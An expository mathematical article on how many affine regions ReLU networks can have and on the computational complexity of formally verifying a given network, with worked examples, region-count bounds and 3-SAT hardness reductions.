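# Expressivity of a neural network at a given size and the computational complexity of verifying it

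## ReLU networks, affine regions and the verification question

A neural network is a function that passes its input through successive layers of simple units called neurons. In the most common kind, each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last operation, max(0, z), is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and a network of such neurons is a ReLU network. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and on each region its output is an affine function of the input, meaning a linear function plus a constant, so the graph of the whole function consists of flat pieces.

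Some researchers count these pieces to measure what a network of a given size can express. Others study how much computation it takes to prove that a trained network meets a specification on every input in some set, which matters when the network steers a car or controls a machine. Both kinds of work deal with the same pieces, but answering one question does not necessarily answer the other.

### Networks and their regions

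Let d be the number of inputs. The first hidden layer of a ReLU network maps an input x to max(0, Wx + b), where W is a weight matrix, b is a bias vector and the maximum is taken in each coordinate. Each later hidden layer does the same to the previous layer's output, with its own weights and biases. The output layer applies only an affine map. The depth L is the number of hidden layers, the width n is the largest number of neurons in any hidden layer, and the size is the total number of hidden neurons. Some sources also count the output layer, so their ℓ-layer network has L = ℓ − 1. The architecture consists only of the layer sizes. The encoding size is the number of bits needed to write all weights and biases as fractions.

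A neuron is on at an input if its weighted sum plus bias is positive there, and off otherwise. Once it is settled which neurons are on, every maximum disappears from the formula: a neuron that is on passes its argument through, a neuron that is off contributes zero, and what remains is a chain of affine maps, which is itself affine. An activation region is a full-dimensional set of inputs on which the same neurons are on. An affine region is a maximal full-dimensional set on which the function is one affine map, whether or not the set is connected. Activation regions depend on how the network is built, affine regions only on the function it computes. (These are two of six definitions that Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, found in use.)

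A small network from the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes the difference visible. It has two inputs, one hidden layer of three neurons and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂), h₃ = max(0, −x₂), y = h₁ + h₂ − h₃.

Since h₂ − h₃ equals x₂, the output is max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs. The neuron h₁ switches along the diagonal x₁ = x₂, and h₂ and h₃ switch along the horizontal axis x₂ = 0. These two lines cut the plane into four sectors.

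| Sector | Neurons that are on | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A: x₁ > x₂ and x₂ > 0 | h₁, h₂ | (x₁ − x₂) + x₂ = x₁ |
| B: x₁ > x₂ and x₂ < 0 | h₁, h₃ | (x₁ − x₂) − (−x₂) = x₁ |
| C: x₁ < x₂ and x₂ > 0 | h₂ | x₂ |
| D: x₁ < x₂ and x₂ < 0 | h₃ | −(−x₂) = x₂ |

Three neurons allow eight combinations of on and off, but only four of these occur over a positive area, because h₂ and h₃ are never on together and are both off only on the axis, which has no area. So the network has four activation regions. It has only two affine regions, because it computes one affine map on A and B and another on C and D.

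With one hidden layer, all borders are straight lines (hyperplanes in higher dimensions), but a second layer can produce bent ones. In an example from Stargalla and colleagues, the first layer outputs max(0, x₁), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and a neuron in the second layer receives −max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂). This simplifies to x₂ − max(0, x₁). The neuron therefore switches along the curve x₂ = max(0, x₁), which follows the horizontal axis to the left of the origin and turns up the diagonal to the right. In a deep network, a single neuron's border can bend in this way at many earlier borders, which is how depth multiplies regions.

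### The verification problem

Given a network f, a set P of inputs and a set Q of permitted outputs, the verification problem is to decide whether f(x) lies in Q for every x in P. An input in P whose output lies outside Q is a violation. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) takes P and Q to be bounded sets defined by finitely many linear inequalities, which covers much of what engineers want to check. For an image classifier, P may contain all images that differ from a given one by at most a small amount in each pixel, and Q the outputs that rank the correct label first. For a controller, P may be a range of sensor readings and Q the safe commands.

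The network is affine on each activation region, so searching for a violation there is a linear program (LP), the problem of maximising a linear function under linear inequalities. LPs are solvable in polynomial time. This suggests a complete method: on every activation region, solve one LP for each inequality that defines Q.

For Bollig's network, let P be the triangle given by x₁ ≥ −1, x₂ ≥ −1 and x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2, with corners (−1, −1), (4, −1) and (−1, 1.5), and let the specification be that the output never exceeds 3. Each sector gives one LP. (The function is continuous, so the LPs may include the borders.)

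- In A the output is x₁. Its maximum under the triangle's inequalities and x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ 0 is 2, at (2, 0).
- In B the output is again x₁, now with x₂ ≤ 0, and the maximum is 4, at (4, −1).
- In C the output is x₂ and the maximum is 1.5, at (−1, 1.5).
- In D the output is x₂ with x₂ ≤ 0, and the maximum is 0, at the origin for instance.

The specification fails at (4, −1). If the permitted limit were 4, the specification would hold, and the four LPs together would prove it. A single LP can refute a specification if its region contains a violation, but this method needs all the LPs to prove one. Two LPs would have been enough here, because A and B together form a half-plane with a single affine map, and so do C and D. But an algorithm that goes through on/off patterns solves four unless it is designed to merge such regions.

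### Two questions and their quantifiers

In the slides of his doctoral defence, *Expressivity and Complexity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Grillo (2025) poses two questions: which functions an architecture can represent, and what properties the function has once the weights are given. The first question quantifies over the weights θ, while the second concerns the function f_θ for a fixed θ.

- Expressivity. Given an architecture and a function g: does there exist θ such that f_θ(x) = g(x) for all x?
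- Verification. Given θ, P and Q: does f_θ(x) lie in Q for all x in P?

When g is the maximum of two numbers, the answer to the expressivity question is yes for one hidden layer of three neurons, as Bollig's weights prove, but no for two neurons. The function max(x₁, x₂) bends only along the diagonal x₁ = x₂. If just one of the two neurons switches along some other line, the output bends there too. If both switch along the same other line, their bends may cancel, but then the output has no bend on the diagonal. So every neuron that contributes must switch on the diagonal. Such a neuron depends only on the difference x₁ − x₂, and so would the output, but max(1, 1) and max(2, 2) differ even though the difference is 0 in both cases.

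Bollig gives a second network with the same three-neuron architecture but less tidy weights, such as 0.33, 1.13 and −1.03. It seems to approximate the maximum of its two inputs, with outputs of 3.049 at (3, 2), 9.026 at (4, 9) and 92.79 at (4, 93). Bollig's specification language can relate the output to the input, so a specification can require an error of at most 0.1. The network violates this specification at (4, 93), where its output is off by 0.21. Verification has to check the given weights, even though better ones exist for the same architecture.

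The same gap separates two uses of the word "regions". As a measure of expressivity, the count is the largest number of affine regions over all choices of weights, whereas a verifier deals only with the regions of the network it is given. Three lines in general position cut the plane into seven pieces, and with positive output weights all seven carry different affine maps, so one layer of three neurons on two inputs can produce seven regions. Bollig's exact maximum has the same architecture but only two regions. His approximate version, also with this architecture, has six because its three neurons switch along three different lines through the origin.

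### Notions from complexity theory

Complexity theorists classify problems by how running time grows with input length, which for a network means its encoding size. The class P (unrelated to the input set above) contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, such as deciding whether a system of linear inequalities has a solution.

NP contains the problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. "Does this network violate its specification?" is in NP because the on/off pattern at a violation, together with the inequality of Q that fails, is a certificate that one LP can confirm. According to Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, verification papers have been re-proving this result for a decade, although it is a special case of a theorem from 1985. coNP contains the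 problems in which every "no" has such a certificate. The verification problem asks whether the specification holds for all x in P, so it is in coNP, since a violation is a certificate for "no". Nobody knows of short certificates for every specification that holds.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is the class of problems that involve counting certificates, such as the on/off patterns a network realises. A count also shows whether any certificates exist, so counting is at least as hard as deciding.

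A reduction from one problem to another translates every instance of the first, in polynomial time, into an instance of the second with the same answer. A fast algorithm for the second problem then gives one for the first. The usual starting point is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "a or not b or c". A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also lies in NP. The terms coNP-hard and coNP-complete are defined the same way for coNP. No polynomial-time algorithm solves an NP-hard or coNP-hard problem on all instances unless P = NP, which most researchers doubt. This applies to the worst case, and many individual instances may still be easy.

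All of this assumes the weights are known. Each unknown value is then multiplied by a constant, so every condition is linear within a given on/off pattern. If the weights are also unknown, the conditions contain products of unknowns and become polynomial. Wurm proves that verification over a range of possible weights is complete for ∃ℝ, the class of problems that reduce to asking whether polynomial equations and inequalities have a real solution. This class contains NP and is probably larger. The result holds even for networks whose neurons compute the identity, for which verification with known weights is in P. Quantifying over weights, which distinguishes expressivity from verification, can therefore change the complexity by itself.

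The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, is that no algorithm solves 3-SAT on v variables in 2^{o(v)} time, where the exponent grows more slowly than linearly in v. Trying all assignments takes about 2^v steps. If a reduction turns a formula with v variables into a network with v inputs, then no algorithm can solve the resulting problem on networks with d inputs in 2^{o(d)} time unless ETH is false.

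Finally, a problem that is hard in general may be manageable when some parameter k, such as the input dimension, is small. It is fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm solves it in time g(k) times a polynomial in the input length, where g can grow arbitrarily fast but the polynomial's degree does not depend on k. The class XP also allows the degree to grow with k. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, study whether a single ReLU layer ever maps two different inputs to the same output. For a layer with n neurons and input dimension d, checking every region takes about n^d steps, up to a polynomial factor, which is an XP running time. Their algorithm takes (d + 1)^d steps, again up to a polynomial factor, which makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable in d. With three inputs and a thousand neurons, n^d is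 a billion and (d + 1)^d is 64, and only the polynomial factor in their algorithm's running time grows as neurons are added.

### From counting regions to the cost of verification

Solving one LP per region takes time that grows with the number of regions, which can be very large. For width n, depth L and d inputs, it is at most on the order of n^{Ld}, as Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) note in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, so plain enumeration soon becomes impractical as d or L grows. *Hyperlyve* (2026) describes a method for certifying the stability of a control system with a ReLU network, and attributes most of the method's computation to finding the activation regions and their corners.

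This leaves open whether architectures with many attainable regions are hard to verify and those with few are easy. In 2020, Ferlez and Shoukry knew of no hardness theorem for networks with a fixed number of inputs and a growing number of neurons. They knew only of examples in which the number of affine regions grows exponentially, and they wrote that these "merely suggest" that verification is hard. The cost of a method that visits every region is only an upper bound on the difficulty of the problem, since another method might not have to visit them all. Verification may also be difficult when there are few affine regions, because a function with a single affine region may come from a network with many activation regions, and the verifier has to establish that they all carry the same map.

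## What a count of affine regions measures

"The number of regions" can refer to four numbers, given here in parentheses for Bollig's exact maximum network: the largest count that any choice of weights produces in an architecture (seven), the number of activation regions of one network (four), the number of affine regions of the function it computes (two), and the number of regions that meet a given input set (one, if the set is the square with opposite corners (2, 0.5) and (3, 1.5)).

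Most expressivity theorems bound the maximum number of affine regions, because that number depends only on the architecture. The number inside a verifier's input set may be smaller by many orders of magnitude.

### Six definitions

The count depends on what qualifies as a region, even for one network with known weights. Stargalla and colleagues compare the six definitions in use on the full network from which the earlier example of a bent border was taken. It has two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each. The second layer outputs max(0, x₂ − max(0, x₁)), max(0, x₂) and max(0, −x₂), and the output neuron adds the first and third and subtracts the second. The result simplifies to max(−x₂, min(0, −x₁)), which is 0 in the upper left quadrant, −x₁ in the part of the upper right quadrant above the diagonal, and −x₂ everywhere else.

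| Definition | What forms one region | Count in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Activation region of any dimension | all inputs with the same on/off pattern | 7 |
| 2. Full-dimensional activation region | the same, without patterns that occur only on a set of lower dimension | 5 |
| 3. Convex region | one cell in the smallest possible division of the input space into convex polyhedra on which the function is affine | 4 |
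| 4. Open connected region | a maximal open connected set with one affine map | 3 |
| 5. Closed connected region | a maximal closed, connected and full-dimensional set with one affine map | 3 |
| 6. Affine region | a maximal full-dimensional set with one affine map, connected or not | 3 |

The difference between 7 and 5 comes from the two halves of the horizontal axis, the only places where the neurons for x₂ and −x₂ are both off. The function has three affine maps, but the set where it equals −x₂ covers an angle of 225 degrees and so is not convex. Dividing the plane into convex pieces therefore requires splitting that set, which gives four pieces.

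Other functions distinguish the last three definitions. The function max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₂) − max(0, x₁ − x₂) is zero on two opposite quadrants that touch only at the origin. These quadrants count as two open connected regions but one closed connected region, so the function has six regions under the fourth definition and five under the fifth. A function on the line that is zero except on a single bump has two zero regions under either connected definition, but both belong to the same affine region.

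Stargalla and colleagues prove that, for any network, the counts never increase from one row of the table to the next. An upper bound on activation regions therefore also holds for every definition below it. The number of affine regions does not bound the number of activation regions, since a network that computes a single affine map can have many activation regions. The choice of definition has also caused mistakes. One published algorithm for counting closed connected regions actually counts open connected ones, after a small correction.

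### An upper bound

In a network with one hidden layer, every neuron switches along a hyperplane, so the activation regions are the cells into which n hyperplanes cut d-dimensional space. Let r(n, d) be the largest possible number of cells. When the n-th hyperplane is added to the others, these cut it into at most r(n − 1, d − 1) pieces, because they meet it in hyperplanes of one dimension less. Each piece splits one existing cell in two. This gives

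r(n, d) = r(n − 1, d) + r(n − 1, d − 1), with r(0, d) = r(n, 0) = 1.

The binomial coefficients C(n, k), which count the ways to choose k objects out of n, obey the same kind of rule, and the solution is

r(n, d) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) credits this formula to Zaslavsky (1975). Hyperplanes reach the maximum exactly when they are in general position, which for lines in the plane means that no two are parallel and no three meet at a point. With n = 50, the formula gives 1,276 cells for d = 2 and 2,369,936 for d = 5. When d is at least n, the sum is 2ⁿ, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons, and every on/off combination can occur.

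Neurons in deeper layers have bent borders, but the same formula applies within each activation region of the preceding layers. As Hanin and Rolnick (2019) show in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, a neuron receives a single affine function of the input on each such region, so its border there is part of one hyperplane. A new layer of n neurons can therefore cut each existing region into at most r(n, d) pieces, and L such layers give at most r(n, d)^L activation regions. Since r(n, d) ≤ (n + 1)^d, this bound is O(n^{Ld}) for fixed d and L. Three layers of 50 neurons on two inputs have at most 1,276³ regions, about 2.1 billion, whereas 150 neurons in a single layer have at most 11,326.

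### Folding

An upper bound leaves open whether any weights come near it. Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, shows with a single input that depth can indeed multiply pieces. His building block is the tent map, which two neurons compute on the interval [0, 1]:

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2).

T rises from 0 to 1 on the left half of the interval, where it equals 2x, and falls back to 0 on the right half, where it equals 2 − 2x. Each half thus covers the whole interval [0, 1], as if the interval had been folded in the middle and stretched to its old length. If a function g has p pieces on [0, 1], then g(T(x)) runs through all of them on the left half and through their mirror image on the right half. Applying T twice gives four pieces:

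- 4x for x between 0 and 1/4,
- 2 − 4x between 1/4 and 1/2,
- 4x − 2 between 1/2 and 3/4,
- 4 − 4x between 3/4 and 1.

Applying it L times gives 2^L pieces with slopes 2^L and −2^L. No two pieces have the same affine map, so all the definitions agree on the count except the first, which may also count isolated points. Each layer can absorb the factors 2 and −4 into its incoming weights, so the network has L hidden layers of two neurons each and its size is 2L. By the cell formula, one hidden layer with m neurons and one input produces at most m + 1 pieces, so a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 2^L − 1 neurons for the same function. For L = 10, the deep network has 20 neurons, while the single-layer network needs at least 1,023. With two hidden layers of width n, (n + 1)² must be at least 1,024, which allows a width of 31.

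Telgarsky also shows that a shallow network cannot approximate the tenfold tent map well. The map alternates between 0 and 1 at the 1,024 points i/1024, for i from 0 to 1,023, and these values serve as the points' labels. A function with t pieces crosses the level 1/2 at most 2t − 1 times, so as a classifier it is constant on each of at most 2t intervals. In any interval that contains three or more of the points, it gets at least a third of them wrong. His bound implies that a single layer of 20 neurons, which has at most 21 pieces, misclassifies at least 30 percent of the points. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a similar separation for deeper networks. For every k, some ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 nodes differs by at least 1/64, on average over the unit cube, from every ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k nodes.

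Montúfar and colleagues use folding with several inputs. They divide the n neurons of a layer into d groups of ⌊n/d⌋, one for each input coordinate. Each group computes a zigzag that folds its coordinate ⌊n/d⌋ times onto the interval from 0 to 1, so together the groups map ⌊n/d⌋^d different cubes onto the same unit cube. Whatever the later layers do on the unit cube, they do in every one of these cubes at once. After L − 1 folding layers, the last layer cuts the unit cube by n hyperplanes in general position, and the total is at least

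⌊n/d⌋^{(L−1)d} · r(n, d).

For three layers of 50 neurons on two inputs, this lower bound is 498 million regions, about a quarter of the upper bound. An earlier construction, in *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013), had an exponent of L − 1 instead of (L − 1)d.

A network that can produce many affine pieces cannot necessarily choose them freely. The tenfold tent map has 1,024 pieces, but its network has only 61 weights and biases. Specifying an arbitrary continuous function with 1,024 affine pieces on an interval takes 2,048 numbers: 1,023 breakpoints, 1,024 slopes and a starting value. The pieces of a folded function are copies of one another, a rigidity that Montúfar and colleagues also note. Telgarsky proved a similar limit in 2016 for any fixed architecture. If enough points are given random labels, then with high probability every choice of weights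 gets at least a quarter of them wrong. The number of points needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of parameters and layers.

So a maximum that is too small shows that an architecture cannot compute a given function. For example, an architecture with at most 21 pieces cannot compute a function with 1,024. If the maximum is large enough, the architecture may still be unable to compute the function for other reasons.

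### Counts in typical networks

The large region count is also sensitive to changes in the weights. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) gives a simple example. If aT with a ≤ 1/2 replaces the tent map T, its output never exceeds 1/2, so the next layer uses only the rising half of the tent and multiplies its input by 2a. The L-fold composition is then a(2a)^{L−1}·T, which has two pieces on [0, 1] for every L. The architecture is the same, and with a = 1/2 the only change is that the factors 2 and −4 become 1 and −2. The paper also proves that the deep sawtooth loses its advantage if one measures a network's size by a norm, roughly the magnitude of its weights, instead of by its number of neurons.

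When Hanin and Rolnick (*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, 2019) added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, the number of pieces fell sharply. Montúfar and colleagues had argued that the high counts are stable, since every region has positive volume and survives small enough changes to the weights. Both statements are correct. The set of weights with very many regions has positive volume, but it may be so small that neither random initialisation nor training ever reaches it.

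Hanin and Rolnick's two papers of 2019 ask how many regions a network has when its weights are random. With one input, a neuron adds a border wherever its argument crosses zero. If the argument has a moderate slope and the bias is spread over a reasonable range, this happens only a few times per neuron on average, whichever layer the neuron is in. For a neuron to cross zero thousands of times, its argument must either swing very widely or line up exactly with the bias, as in the tent map. They prove that the expected number of regions on an interval is proportional to its length times the number of neurons. For d inputs and N ≥ d neurons in total, the expected number of activation regions in a sufficiently large cube is at most

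volume of the cube · (cN)^d / d!,

where c depends on how large the gradients and how concentrated the biases are, but not otherwise on the depth.

Their experiments used fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Along straight lines through the origin and a random training image, the number of regions at initialisation was almost exactly the number of neurons, N. It dipped early in training, rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its initial value for 20 epochs. They averaged over 100 lines in each of six runs, and the networks reached 95 to 98 percent accuracy on test images. On planes through the origin and two training images, the count began at about N²/2 and again changed little.

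Hanin and Rolnick also tried to force the number up by training networks with three layers of 32 neurons to memorise random labels for random points in the plane, a task in which additional regions should help. The predicted count for these 96 neurons is 96²/2 = 4,608. The count rose with the amount of memorised data, but only by a small factor, until the task became so hard that training failed. By the folding bound, other weights in the same architecture produce more than 34 million regions. A single layer of 96 neurons in general position produces 4,657, so the trained deep networks resembled shallow ones in their number of regions.

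These results support the claim that a network has few regions when its input, or the slice of input space examined, is low-dimensional. They do not imply that an image classifier has few regions in its full input space. When N ≤ d, the theorem guarantees only that the expected count per unit of volume is at most 2^N, and a single random layer of 96 neurons on 784 inputs has 2⁹⁶ regions, about 8 · 10²⁸. The theorem also assumes that gradients and biases stay within bounds. Hanin and Rolnick can justify this assumption for wide networks at initialisation, but for trained networks they rely on the experiments.

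They also measured the distance from a random input to the nearest border between regions. The average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training. An input set that is a small enough neighbourhood of a typical input therefore lies in only one region, but the neighbourhood has to shrink as the network grows.

Later work has mostly confirmed the gap between maximum and typical counts. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) reports estimated region counts for depths 2 to 4 and widths 4 to 128, averaged over five random seeds. At width 128, doubling the depth from 2 to 4 raised the mean estimate by a factor of 1.6, from 4,399 to about 7,060 regions, while the theoretical upper bound rose from 66 million to about 4 · 10¹⁵. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that some of Hanin and Rolnick's experiments suggest slightly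 more regions in shallow networks than in deep ones. It also notes that other researchers have extended the average-case results to networks whose neurons take maxima of several affine functions.

The finding that training barely changes the count has held up less well. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) reviews a study in which the number of regions near the training points dropped rather suddenly late in training, while the network became more robust to adversarial changes to its input. It also covers a study of networks trained by reinforcement learning, in which the density of regions along the system's paths through its state space fell during training. Both reductions widen the distance to the maximum.

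### The difficulty of counting

Hanin and Rolnick counted regions exactly by adding neurons one at a time and checking which regions in a running list each neuron splits. This is practical on a line or a plane, but for N neurons in d dimensions the list grows roughly like N^d. Stargalla and colleagues asked whether any method could do much better in general, and found that exact counting is #P-hard under all six definitions, even with one hidden layer.

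The cell formula gives the exact number of regions for one layer only when the hyperplanes are in general position, and hyperplanes in special position can encode hard problems. For example, a graph defines an arrangement with a coordinate xᵢ for each node i and a hyperplane xᵢ = xⱼ for each edge between nodes i and j. Each cell determines which of the two coordinates is larger for every edge, and so gives each edge a direction. The directions can never form a cycle, since no numbers satisfy x₁ < x₂ < x₃ < x₁, and every choice of directions without a cycle corresponds to a cell. A triangle's three edges can be directed in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so its hyperplanes make six cells. Counting the cells therefore means counting the graph's acyclic orientations, which is #P-complete for arbitrary graphs.

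Stargalla and colleagues turn the hyperplanes into a network by picking a point x* inside some cell and writing each hyperplane as w·x = 0, with the sign of w chosen so that w·x* is positive. The network outputs the sum of the terms max(0, w·x). On each cell this equals s·x, where s is the sum of the vectors w whose neurons are on. If two cells had the same s, the vectors that are on only in the first cell would have the same sum as those that are on only in the second. But at a point y inside the first cell, the vectors on only in that cell have a positive product with y, and those on only in the second have a negative one, so the two sums differ. Every cell therefore has its own affine map, all six counts equal the number of cells, and an algorithm for any of them would count acyclic orientations.

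Nobody knows whether the count can be approximated efficiently for a single hidden layer. With more layers, Stargalla and colleagues rule this out for the four definitions that depend only on the function, unless P = NP. With two hidden layers, it is already NP-hard to tell one region from several. For three hidden layers, they start from a logical formula with d variables and build a network with d inputs. The graph of the network's function has a small pyramid with 2^d faces around every corner of the unit cube that corresponds to a satisfying assignment, and the function is zero elsewhere. If k assignments satisfy the formula, the network has exactly 1 + k·2^d open connected regions. An unsatisfiable formula in 20 variables thus gives one region and a satisfiable one gives at least 1,048,577, so even an estimate off by a factor of a million would be enough to decide whether the formula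 is satisfiable.

The same reduction makes exact counting #P-hard even for networks with relatively few regions, because k is the number of satisfying assignments. For two hidden layers, the approximation result is slightly weaker. Stargalla and colleagues sum m copies of a network, each with its own inputs, where the network has one region if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least two otherwise. The sum then has either one region or at least 2^m, so it is NP-hard to approximate the count within a factor of 2^{O(d^{1−ε})} for any fixed ε between 0 and 1. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no algorithm can count regions exactly in 2^{o(d)} time for any fixed number of hidden layers greater than or equal to two.

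Polynomial memory is enough to count both kinds of activation region and affine regions, although the running time may be exponential. For activation regions, the algorithm goes through all 2^N on/off patterns and uses linear programs to check which ones occur. Doing the same for affine regions would require storing every map already found, so the algorithm instead goes through all possible coefficients of an affine map and checks whether some activation region has that map. For convex regions, Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether any finite algorithm exists. They suggest looking for faster methods for networks trained by gradient descent, since Hanin and Rolnick's measurements indicate that such networks have far fewer regions than the worst case.

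## How hard it is to verify a given network

A verifier knows the weights, so the difficulty must lie in the search over inputs. Most hardness theorems concern this search, which is the problem of deciding whether some input in P produces an output in a bad set given by linear inequalities. A violation of Q breaks at least one of Q's inequalities, so running the search once per inequality is enough to verify the network. If deciding whether a violation exists is NP-hard, then verification is coNP-hard, because the two questions have opposite answers.

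Each theorem holds for a collection of networks in which some quantities stay fixed and others grow. Verification may take polynomial time or be NP-hard, depending on which quantities are fixed.

### A formula turned into a network

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues presented a verifier for ReLU networks and argued that the search for a violation is NP-complete. They translate a 3-SAT formula into a network with one input per variable, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, retrace the construction, in which small subnetworks replace the logical connectives:

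- "not x" becomes 1 − x.
- "x or y or z" becomes 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y − z), which is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1.
- "and" becomes the sum of the clause values, which equals the number m of clauses exactly if every clause has the value 1.

The bad output is m, so if every input is 0 or 1, a violation is the same thing as a satisfying assignment. But linear inequalities that allow an input to be 0 or 1 also allow every value in between. Katz and colleagues therefore gave each input x an additional output, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x + ε − 1), for a small ε. This output was meant to lie between 0 and ε only if x is within ε of 0 or 1.

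Sälzer and Lange point out that this output lies between 0 and ε for every x from 0 to 1. The error is serious. If every input is 1/2, all the additional outputs are 0 and every clause has the value 1, because three halves add up to more than 1. The network then produces the bad output for every formula, satisfiable or not. Sälzer and Lange replace the faulty expression by |x − 1/2| − 1/2, which two ReLU neurons can compute and which is zero only at 0 and 1. (Katz and colleagues made a different repair in a later, extended version.)

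Sälzer and Lange then show that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough. For a formula with v variables, their network computes

y = Σᵢ |xᵢ − 1/2| − Σ_C max(0, 1 − s_C(x)),

where the second sum runs over the clauses C, and s_C(x) adds up the values of the clause's three parts, xᵢ for a plain variable and 1 − xᵢ for a negated one. This takes 2v + m hidden neurons. On the unit cube, the first sum is at most v/2 and reaches this value only at the corners. The second sum subtracts 1 at a corner for every clause that the corresponding assignment leaves unsatisfied. So the output v/2 occurs exactly if the formula is satisfiable.

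For example, the formula (a or b or c) and (not a or b or not c) and (not b or c or d) gives a network with four inputs and 11 hidden neurons. At (0, 1, 1, 0) every clause is true and the output is 2. At (1, 0, 1, 0) the second clause is false and the output is 1. At the centre of the cube the output is 0.

If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output is at most v/2 − 1. Let δᵢ be the distance from xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1, so that the first sum is v/2 − Σδᵢ. Rounding x to the nearest corner gives an assignment that makes some clause false. At x, the three parts of this clause equal the δᵢ of its three variables, so the clause subtracts at least 1 minus the sum of these three δᵢ. Together the two sums give at most v/2 − 1. A verifier that proves the output is at most v/2 − 1 on the unit cube therefore also proves that no assignment satisfies the formula.

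Sälzer and Lange prove that, for any positive rational numbers p and q, verification remains NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −p, 0 or q (for instance, −1, 0 or 1). This theorem is separate from the one about a single hidden layer, because its proof uses networks with six hidden layers, and many of their neurons omit the ReLU. The problem also remains NP-hard if each neuron has at most two nonzero incoming weights.

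### Certificates for violations and for safety

Sälzer and Lange show that the search for a violation is in NP by using the neurons' on/off pattern as the certificate, which takes one bit per neuron. A single LP can check a pattern. Its inequalities describe P and the bad outputs, and keep each neuron's argument on the side of zero that the pattern prescribes. Katz and colleagues had earlier argued that the problem is in NP because one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the output, but they gave no bound on the number of digits the input needs, so their certificate might not be short.

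This also gives the missing bound on the length of a violating input. If an LP with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the LP. So if a network has a violating input, it has one that can be written in polynomially many digits, and that input can itself serve as a certificate.

For Bollig's network on the triangle with the limit 3, the pattern "h₁ and h₃ on, h₂ off" is such a certificate. The LP's solutions are the points of the triangle with x₁ ≥ x₂, x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ > 3, and (4, −1) is one of them.

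Verification is hard only because a network can have so many activation patterns. N neurons have at most 2^N patterns, so if N is bounded, an algorithm can check them all in polynomial time, even as the number of inputs, the specification and the encoding size grow.

A proof of safety has to cover every pattern. Each pattern has a short proof that its region contains no violation because, by linear programming duality, there are multipliers with which the inequalities add up to the required bound. But writing out one such proof per pattern can take exponential space. If every specification that holds had a certificate of polynomial length, verification would be in NP. Since verification is also coNP-complete, NP would then equal coNP, which most complexity theorists doubt.

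Individual specifications may still have short proofs. Bollig's network is safe with the limit 4, and two additions prove it. The output is always x₁ or x₂. Adding x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2 to −2x₂ ≤ 2 gives x₁ ≤ 4, and adding x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 2 to −x₁ ≤ 1 gives 2x₂ ≤ 3, so x₂ ≤ 3/2. Both bounds hold on the whole triangle, so the proof doesn't have to treat the four sectors separately. No known form of proof stays this short for every safe network.

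### One hidden layer and any input set

Sälzer and Lange's proof depends on the corners of the unit cube, but verification can be hard even when the inputs are unrestricted. In their 2024 paper on injectivity and surjectivity, Froese and colleagues study whether any input gives a positive output in a network with one hidden layer, one output and no biases. They call this problem positivity and prove that it is NP-complete.

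The reduction starts from a graph whose edges have positive and negative integer weights. The question is whether one can divide the nodes into two groups so that the weights of the edges between the groups add up to a positive number, and this is NP-complete. The network has one input xᵢ for each node i, and two neurons for each edge compute |xᵢ − xⱼ|. The output is

f(x) = Σ wᵢⱼ · |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

summed over all edges. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, the output is exactly the total weight between the groups.

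If any other input produces a positive output, some division does too. Suppose a threshold moves from the smallest input value to the largest, at each moment dividing the nodes into those with larger inputs and the rest. The threshold separates nodes i and j over a stretch of length |xᵢ − xⱼ|, so the output is the sum, over the divisions that occur, of each division's total weight times the length of the stretch over which it occurs. If the sum is positive, at least one of these total weights is positive.

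For example, for a triangle with w₁₂ = 2, w₁₃ = −1 and w₂₃ = −3, the network's output at (3, 1, 0) is 4 − 3 − 3 = −2. Thresholds from 0 to 1 separate node 3 from the others, and this division has weight −4. Thresholds from 1 to 3 separate node 1 from the others, and this division has weight 1. Multiplying each weight by the length of its threshold range and adding the results gives the same output, −4 · 1 + 1 · 2 = −2. The second division has a positive weight, so the network's output is positive for some input, such as (1, 0, 0), where it is 1.

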